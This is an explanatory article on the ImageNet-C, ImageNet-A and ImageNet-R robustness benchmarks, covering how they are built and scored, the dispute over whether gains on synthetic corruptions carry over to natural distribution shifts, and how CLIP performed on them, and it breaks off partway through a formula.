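# Influence and critiques of the ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R robustness benchmarks

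## How are ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R built and scored?

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are test sets for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one name from a fixed list of classes. Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, released them with several groups of co-authors between 2019 and 2021. Each set measures robustness, or how well a classifier copes with pictures unlike those it learned from. ImageNet-C contains ordinary photographs with artificial damage such as noise or blur. ImageNet-A contains undamaged photographs that a widely used classifier got wrong. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

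All three benchmarks derive from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000-class version was for years the standard training and test set for image classifiers. To build that version, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, paid online workers to check what each one showed, and gave each a single label (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Developers train a classifier on the training images and report its top-1 error, the share of validation images for which its first choice differs from the label.

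The organisers collected the training and validation images in much the same way, so a low validation error shows only that a classifier can handle more images of the kind it learned from. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model trained on and those it is tested on, and researchers call images from such a different source out-of-distribution, or OOD. In all three benchmarks the shift changes the images but not the meaning of the labels, so a blurred picture of a dog still counts as a dog. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, a later benchmark of corrupted images, describe this as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the image, stays the same. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if someone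 modified existing images to produce it, and natural if the test uses only unmodified images. ImageNet-C is synthetic on this definition. ImageNet-A is natural, and by the same definition so is ImageNet-R.

### Average damage and worst-case attack

When Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, presented ImageNet-C, many researchers used the word "robustness" for something narrower, namely resistance to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered very slightly, with a particular classifier in view, so that the classifier errs. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two notions side by side. Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its label and D the distribution of ordinary images. Corruption robustness is

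$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

where C is a set of corruptions, each of which counts in proportion to its frequency in the world. Adversarial robustness is commonly

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where δ is a change to the image and b is a small limit on its size. The first formula averages over damage that nobody chose, and the second takes the most harmful change within the limit.

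In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that making a model more robust to adversarial changes did not necessarily make it more robust to common corruptions. They also thought robustness to common corruptions often matters more in practice, since a self-driving car encounters hail and faulty sensor pixels whether or not anyone is attacking it.

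### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and applied 15 types of corruption to them by algorithm. The types fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of these imitate problems that occur with real cameras and files. For instance, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Each type has five severities, from barely noticeable to nearly unrecognisable, which gives 75 versions of every photograph and 3.75 million test images. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within each severity, so that no two images have the same fog. They saved everything as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian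 noise also has a little compression damage.

Models tested on ImageNet-C should not be trained on its 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier handles types of damage it has not seen. Training on them would make a model look more robust than it is. Developers may use any other training data, including images with other distortions such as uniform noise. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The rule works only if the original training images are mostly free of the 15 corruptions. According to Li and colleagues, web-scraped training sets no longer meet this condition for most of the corruption types.

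Scoring begins with ordinary error rates. Write E for the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) adds up the errors over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores exactly 100. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The average weights all 15 types equally, whereas the definition of corruption robustness above weights them by how often they occur.

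A second score subtracts the error on clean images first, so as to measure how far a classifier falls:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The average of these 15 values is the relative mCE.

### Reading the ResNet-50 score

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers have long used as a reference model, has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. It is tempting to take the second figure as the share of corrupted images that the network gets wrong, all the more so because Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves often print it with a percent sign. It is a ratio, however. They also list AlexNet's average error on each corruption, and with these one can turn the ratios back into approximate error rates:

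| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | about 71% | 104 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | about 32% | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | about 47% | 132 |
| Mean of all 15 | 78.9% | 76.7 | about 61% | 105.0 |

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reports that ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 39.0% on the corrupted images, an error rate of about 61%, and an mCE of 76.7. Unlike an error rate, an mCE can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images, has an mCE of 104.4. Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight to gains on the milder corruptions. One percentage point of error changes the CE by about 1.8 on brightness, but by about 1.1 on impulse noise, where AlexNet fails 92.3%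 of the time.

In the table, mCE improves from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, but relative mCE worsens from 100 to 105.0. The average error on corrupted images fell by about 18 points, from 78.9% to 61%, while the error on clean images fell by 19.6 points, from 43.5% to 23.9%. The gap between clean and corrupted error therefore grew from about 35 points to about 37. The clearest example is JPEG compression, which raises AlexNet's error by about 17 points and ResNet-50's by about 23, although ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors.

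Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the gains in mCE mostly reflected better overall accuracy. "Barely changed" seems right for ResNet-50, since its relative mCE of 105.0 would be just under 100, AlexNet's score, without two corruptions, elastic distortion and JPEG compression. VGG-19, which came between the two networks, did clearly worse, with a relative mCE of 122.9. The relative score also makes weak models look more robust, because it subtracts the error on clean images, and a classifier that is already wrong about nearly everything can't get much worse when the images are corrupted. AlexNet was already wrong on 43.5% of clean photographs.

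Even among the early networks, higher clean accuracy did not always mean a better robustness score. DenseNet-121, a network with denser links between its layers, has a clean error rate of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4) is lower and its relative mCE (92.8) is much lower. Such cases are a good reason to score robustness separately from clean accuracy.

ImageNet-C figures from different papers are not always directly comparable. Xie and colleagues tested one network, EfficientNet-L2, on two released versions of the set and got an mCE of 47.5 with images 224 pixels wide and 42.5 with images 299 pixels wide. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 with different code and got an mCE of 80.6 instead of 76.7. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 corruptions, which matches the 15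 plus the four meant for tuning. Many recent papers don't report mCE. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), on models that adapt while in use, follows earlier work in reporting results only at severity 5, the harshest level, and accuracy at that level can't be converted into an mCE.

The 2019 paper also introduced ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable across slightly changed frames.

### ImageNet-A

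The second benchmark, ImageNet-A, uses difficult photographs that already existed instead of artificially damaged images. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues selected the photographs by adversarial filtering, which means they kept only those a chosen model got wrong. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The selection leaves out very similar classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so that any mistake is a serious one, like classifying a Persian cat as a candle.

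The dragonfly class shows how severe the filter was. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies from iNaturalist, a website where users post and label photographs of wildlife. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture, and deleted the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925 pictures, about 11%. They then kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx. This cut the dragonflies to 1,452, so the remaining pictures must have produced at least 97 different wrong answers. From these, graduate students picked 80 by hand, choosing pictures that were clear and showed only one class. With more time, they could have picked hundreds more.

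ImageNet-A is scored by top-1 accuracy. A ResNet-50 must do badly on it because the filter removed the images it could recognise, but networks that took no part in the filtering also do badly. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%, and a ResNet-50 newly trained from scratch scored 2.17%. Blind guessing would score 0.5%, while ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The networks evidently share weaknesses, some of which Hendrycks and colleagues noticed while looking through the candidate images. One was a heavy reliance on colour, texture and background. For example, classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. After further training on 80% of ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 still scored below 2% on the remainder.

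Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at approximately 90%. This is an estimate for their own graduate students, and graduate students had also memorised the class list and chosen the images for clarity, so it is probably too high for people in general. Even a much lower human accuracy would be far above 2%. But the 2% was measured on photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so it doesn't show how often classifiers fail on hard photographs in general.

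The same paper contains ImageNet-O, a companion set of objects from outside the 1,000 classes.

### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020 and published at the conference ICCV in 2021, contains 30,000 renditions, such as paintings and drawings, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet instructions had asked workers for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." People recognise a scene in a line drawing about as quickly as in a photograph, but classifiers rely heavily on natural surface textures, such as fur or bark, and a plush toy or an embroidered dog has a different texture from the real thing.

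Most ImageNet-R images come from Flickr, where the team searched for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "sculpture". A search for "lighthouse cartoon" also returns many unrelated images, so workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, picked out the true lighthouse renditions. Graduate students then checked the results again and removed wrong labels and pictures with more than one class. The team also added line drawings from an earlier collection, after removing mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and a "pirate ship" class that the earlier collectors had got wrong. The choice of classes depended on how many renditions were available (strawberries, for example, are easier to find in art than radiators), but the team did not filter images by whether a model failed on them.

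ImageNet-R is scored by top-1 error. Choosing among its 200 fairly distinct classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, so ResNet-50's 23.9% clean error on the full ImageNet is not a fair baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also tested each model on ImageNet-200, the ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 got 7.9% of those wrong and 63.9% of the renditions, a gap of 56 points. It still did far better than on ImageNet-A, where it failed almost completely. One likely reason is that the ImageNet-R images were not filtered against ResNet-50.

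| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Artificial noise, blur, weather and digital damage | Photographs selected because ResNet-50 fails on them | Art, toys and other renditions replace photographs |
| Source of images | ImageNet validation set | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | Mainly Flickr, plus earlier line drawings |
| Size | 50,000 images × 75 corruptions; 1,000 classes | 7,500 images; 200 classes | 30,000 images; 200 classes |
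| Score | mCE (lower is better; AlexNet = 100) | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error, set against ImageNet-200 |
| First baseline | ResNet-50: 76.7 | DenseNet-121: about 2% | ResNet-50: 63.9%, against 7.9% |

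## Do gains on these benchmarks carry over to natural changes in images?

The value of a good ImageNet-C score depends partly on whether the model also performs well on unmodified photographs from a new source. Researchers began to argue about this in late 2019, when Taori and colleagues posted the first version of their study, titled *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*. Hendrycks and colleagues replied in 2020 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced ImageNet-R. Later that year, Taori and colleagues published an expanded version of their study at the NeurIPS conference and responded to the reply in an appendix.

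### Separating robustness from accuracy

More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so a training method that raises accuracy on a shifted test set may simply have produced a better classifier overall. Relative mCE was an early attempt to separate gains in robustness from gains in overall accuracy. Taori and colleagues instead compare each model with ordinary models that have the same accuracy on the standard test set.

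Write acc₁ for a model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ for its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. To find it, Taori and colleagues take models trained on ImageNet alone, without any robustness intervention, and fit a straight line to their accuracies on a logit scale:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

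The constants a and b differ from one shifted test set to the next. On this scale a gain from 95% to 96% counts for more than a gain from 60% to 61%. Effective robustness is whatever the model achieves beyond the baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

In the example below, the accuracies come from Taori and colleagues and the baseline values are illustrative.

| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Baseline β (illustrative) | ρ |
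|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 68% | +7 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 80% | −4 points |

Model B classifies slightly more of the shifted images correctly than Model A does, but fewer than an ordinary model with B's standard accuracy would. Model A counts as more robust because it classifies more of them correctly than an ordinary model with A's standard accuracy would.

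A positive ρ does not make an intervention useful, however. Suppose a developer had started with model B and obtained model A by some robustness intervention. Effective robustness would have risen by 11 points, and yet the model would now make more mistakes on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the model f′ after the intervention with the model f before it:

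$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Here τ is −1 point. A worthwhile intervention should make both ρ and τ positive.

### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness intervention, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet. The interventions included adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, and various kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of ordinary images to the training set.

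The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection process; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; two sets of video frames; and ImageNet-A. Standard models all lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, but their accuracy on ImageNet predicts their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95).

Many of the interventions gave large effective robustness on artificial corruptions, but this only weakly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on the averaged corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was r = 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. The correlation with effective robustness on ObjectNet was −0.01.

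Some individual corruptions were more predictive than the average. Effective robustness to brightness changes, for instance, measured on test images saved as files, had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 without that training, so brightness robustness was at best a sign of some other factor that helped.

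The video frames are an exception, and their correlations with corruption robustness were 0.61 and 0.52. The paper's abstract omits this exception when it reports "little to no transfer". Taori and colleagues did not settle the reason for it. Compression may be part of the reason, since training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on one of the video sets by 6.3 points. The same training did not improve effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

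More training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness (ρ) of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-L2, trained partly on 300 million images from a Google collection, had 1.1 points, because it lost 7.5 points of accuracy and the baseline predicted a loss of 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, or on fewer of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. This suggests that the larger collections probably don't help through the number of images alone. Their variety may matter, but experiments that only shrink ImageNet can't show this.

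### The reply with DeepAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues tested seven hypotheses, including the claim that synthetic interventions do not help on natural shifts. To test this claim, they devised a new form of augmentation, DeepAugment. It sends each training image through a network that outputs another image, such as a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures or one that sharpens them. It also randomly alters the network's internal weights and signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The resulting picture has strange colours or textures, but a person can still recognise the object. They also combined DeepAugment with AugMix, an earlier method that mixes randomly chosen simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. Neither method uses ImageNet-C's corruptions.

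They evaluated ResNet-50 with these methods on ImageNet-R and on several other natural shifts:

| Test | ResNet-50 | With AugMix | With DeepAugment | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 76.7 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 53.6 |
| Real Blurry Images (error) | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet-R (error) | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| ImageNet-A (error) | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
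| Storefronts in France (error) | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | – |
| DeepFashion Remixed, shifted sets (mean average precision, higher is better) | 55.1 | 57.3 | 56.3 | – |

With both methods, the error on ImageNet-R fell by 10.7 points. Better standard accuracy can't explain this gain, because the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes went from 7.9% to 8.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gain to augmentation that scrambles textures, which makes a network rely on them less and so helps with renditions. That is plausible, but ImageNet-R doesn't isolate texture. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark of gradual image changes, points out that ImageNet-R's pictures also differ from photographs in shape and perspective.

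Real Blurry Images, reported in the 2021 version of the paper, tests ImageNet-C more directly. The team collected its 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for class names plus the word "blurry". Every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and adversarial training, which hurt on simulated blur, hurt on real blur too. The gains were much smaller, though. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs from 65% to 45%, but lowered the error on real blurry photographs only from 58.7% to 51.7%, about a third as much.

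The same augmentations did little to help with other changes. In StreetView StoreFronts, a model sorts pictures of shop fronts into 20 types of business. The training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, and each test set changes only the year, the camera or the country. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% under the same conditions as in training, and hardly more with an older camera (28.6%) or with pictures from 2017 (27.7%). On French shops the error rate rose to 56.7%, and DeepAugment made it slightly worse. Distorting North American pictures is unlikely to imitate the different architecture and storefront designs of French shops. The team was unable to release the images publicly, so other researchers could not check these figures on them.

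DeepFashion Remixed tests models on photographs in which the size, visibility, viewpoint or zoom of the clothes has shifted. Results on it show why gains on shifted images should be compared with gains on unshifted ones. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, raised the average score on the shifted sets from 55.1 to 58.3 and the score on the unshifted test set from 77.6 to 80.8. Both scores rose by 3.2 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22.5 points.

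A model can also have a smaller gap between ordinary pictures and renditions because it does worse on ordinary pictures, as the ImageNet-R results for adversarial training show. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a gap of 43.5 points, compared with 45.2 for DeepAugment with AugMix. But its error on ordinary pictures was 25.1%, over three times that of the plain network, and its error on renditions was 68.6%, compared with the plain network's 63.9%. By the gap alone it would be the most robust ResNet-50 in the comparison, though its relative robustness is −4.7 points. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern in a video test that scores a model on the worst frame near a chosen one. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness (ρ) of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness (τ) of −8.5.

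### Where the two sides disagree

For the NeurIPS version, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their testbed and confirmed the gain. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness (ρ) of 10.2 points with a ResNet-50 and 11.2 with a larger network. They found no effective robustness from DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. In their table of models, the two methods together raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 moved only from −0.77 to −0.08 points.

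The two papers contradict each other on one point. Taori and colleagues wrote that existing interventions offer "little to no improvement on the natural distribution shifts presently available". ImageNet-R is a natural shift by their definition, and an intervention with synthetic images improves accuracy on it by over ten points, so their claim is wrong as a general rule about natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues also overreached when they called ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their results on a thousand blurry photographs support that claim for blur, but their results on photographs of storefronts and clothes count against anything broader.

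Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which models each side grouped together. Across all non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R, and concluded that gains on corruptions do not generally bring gains on ImageNet-R. These models included adversarially trained models, models trained on extra data, and models with other interventions such as augmentation. Within the last group alone, the correlation was 0.76. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone choosing between augmentation methods, and it supports Hendrycks and colleagues.

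The choice of shifts matters as much. ImageNetV2 looks almost like ImageNet, and it isn't obvious what a model would need to be robust against. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis in which Logan Engstrom and others traced much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to statistical bias in how its images were selected. After correcting for this bias, they put the drop at 3.6% instead of 11 to 14%. If that is right, ImageNetV2 leaves little room for any intervention to show an effect. The ObjectNet results are harder to dismiss, because accuracy falls a good deal there and augmentation still does not help.

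Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that robustness is not a single quantity and that researchers should test models on many distribution shifts. Taori and colleagues asked for tests on natural shifts in addition to synthetic ones, but said their results were no reason to stop research on corruptions.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offered a possible reason for the conflict in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. ImageNet-C's rules allow training on distortions that only resemble its own. For example, AugMix can overlay shifted copies of an image, producing an effect that resembles motion blur.

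To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran images through a trained network before and after an alteration and recorded the average change in the network's last hidden layer. They sampled many augmentations from each augmentation method and defined the method's distance from a corruption as the distance between the corruption's average change and that of the nearest sample. Using the nearest sample makes sense because a network can learn from a small share of similar training images. They tested 512 combinations of simple augmentations on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to small images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6).

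Next they built a test set of ten new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets. All the augmentation methods they tried did worse on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut it by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 on the new set. Several models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not decline consistently in this way, so the new set is probably not just harder.

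Judging by these numbers, close to half of the ImageNet-C gain from DeepAugment and AugMix appears to have come from resemblance to the benchmark, and the rest was more general. This estimate is rough because Mintun and colleagues used ready-made DeepAugment models with somewhat different training settings. Patch Gaussian's gain was almost entirely specific to ImageNet-C.

Mintun and colleagues proposed that gains carry over to natural images when the natural change looks like the synthetic one, and that the two sides had tested natural changes that resembled the synthetic ones to different degrees. They did not test this on real photographs. The proposal fits the results on blurry pictures and French shop fronts well, but it fits ImageNet-R less well, because a plush toy differs from a real animal in more than low-level distortion.

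### When standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Effective robustness also assumes that ordinary models fall on a line from which a robust model can stand out. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches them much as the logit scale does. The line fitted with an R² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, they found that changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it less data moved it along the line but not off it.

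On other shifts there was no such line. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as Gaussian noise, also did not give a tight line, though fog did (R² of 0.990).

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where models with higher accuracy on standard test data had lower accuracy on shifted data. On Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of existing networks for one to ten passes through the data. With more passes, accuracy tended to rise slightly on hospitals seen in training and fall on the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they used a training method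 that pushes models to rely on different features. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets.

Such a trade-off can arise when a feature helps in training but misleads later. If cows in the training photographs mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, and a shifted test reverses this, a model that relies more on the ground will do better on the standard test and worse on the shifted one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also turn the correlation negative.

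Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed these cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only models trained for ten passes over the data and put all the networks in one chart, the inverse pattern disappeared from their own results. Taori and colleagues' measure also depends on which models are compared, because β is fitted to them. For ImageNetV2, models fall so close to the line that the choice hardly matters. On a test like Camelyon17, two models with the same standard accuracy can differ by 45 points without any robustness intervention, so a ρ calculated there would mean very little.

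### Tests since 2025

Recent tests on weather are more favourable to synthetic corruptions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene. They found a strong correlation between average scores on artificially corrupted images and on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken in bad weather and at night. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong correlation for corruptions of medium severity, and concludes that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions.

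That conclusion goes too far. Simulated fog resembles real fog, so Mintun and colleagues would expect gains to carry over for this kind of shift. We still don't know whether they carry over to unfamiliar buildings or viewpoints. The correlation is also between raw scores, and a segmentation model that is better in general will do better on both sets of images. Effective robustness was meant to remove that effect.

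*CNS-Bench* tested transfer to real images more directly, by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of its synthetic images and ordinary ImageNet photographs. The model improved on a shifted set of real images, with no significant loss on ImageNet. The paper also found that the ranking of models on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption can change with severity, so even for a single corruption, an average score may not show which model does better at a given severity.

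## How did other researchers use the benchmarks to judge vision models?

The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts was mostly about training methods, but from 2021 on, researchers also used the same test sets to compare different kinds of model. A few studies, such as *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021), used all three sets, but most used one or two. The best-known result, for OpenAI's model CLIP, uses ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R but not ImageNet-C.

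### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP learns from images on the internet and the text that accompanies them. During training, it receives an image and must predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belonged to it. It can then do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images by class names or descriptions without training on the benchmark's labelled images. *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, gives the example of telling dogs from cats by checking whether the model rates "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" as the likelier caption for each picture. The same method works for ImageNet, with 1,000 class names.

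OpenAI compared its best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The two have the same accuracy on ImageNet, but very different accuracies on the shifted sets:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
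| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

The largest difference is partly a product of ImageNet-A's filter, which kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, since ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that model. ImageNet-R had no such filter, so the 51-point difference there is better evidence. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that OpenAI's CLIP models in general have a much higher average accuracy on the five shifted sets in the table than their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

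OpenAI also tested CLIP on two sets of video frames, for a total of seven natural shifts. Following Taori and colleagues, it separated natural shifts from synthetic ones such as ImageNet-C, so the comparison does not cover noise, blur or compression. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) later tested CLIP more broadly and found gains in effective robustness on natural shifts, but CLIP generally did not improve on standard models in the other tests.

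### What happened when CLIP trained on ImageNet

OpenAI suspected that ordinary models "cheat" on benchmarks by being trained only for the test. To check this, it kept CLIP's features, the numbers the network uses to represent an image, and fitted a simple classifier to them using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

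Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4% but almost eliminated its advantage in effective robustness. The adapted model still classified about 75% of ImageNet-A and 84% of ImageNet-R correctly. Its effective robustness fell mainly because the measure compares a model with ordinary models of the same ImageNet accuracy, and an ordinary model at 85.4% should do much better on shifted images than one at 76.2%. For someone who needs a classifier, gaining nine points on ordinary photographs may well be worth losing a few on drawings.

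A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing classifiers with similar ImageNet accuracy. With 16 labelled examples per class, the fitted classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as zero-shot CLIP but less robust, so the fitting itself removes some robustness. OpenAI did not conclude that training on ImageNet causes the poor robustness of ordinary models, because CLIP also differs from them in learning from text and in using a large, varied training set.

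### Effective robustness when training data differ

Effective robustness depends on a model's standard accuracy, which researchers had measured on ImageNet for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) objected in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that ImageNet is the natural standard test only for models trained on it.

They showed the problem with two groups of models, 36 trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP-like models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images. They plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 against its accuracy on ImageNet. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. When they plotted the same ImageNetV2 results against accuracy on a test set held out from YFCC, the ImageNet models looked more robust. Each group benefits when the standard test comes from the other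 group's data, because it does poorly on that test and the baseline therefore predicts a low accuracy on shifted images, which is easy to exceed.

Their alternative uses both standard tests at once. Let x be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test set from the other training collection. The baseline becomes

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x,y)}{1-\beta(x,y)} = w_x\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + w_y\ln\frac{y}{1-y} + b$$

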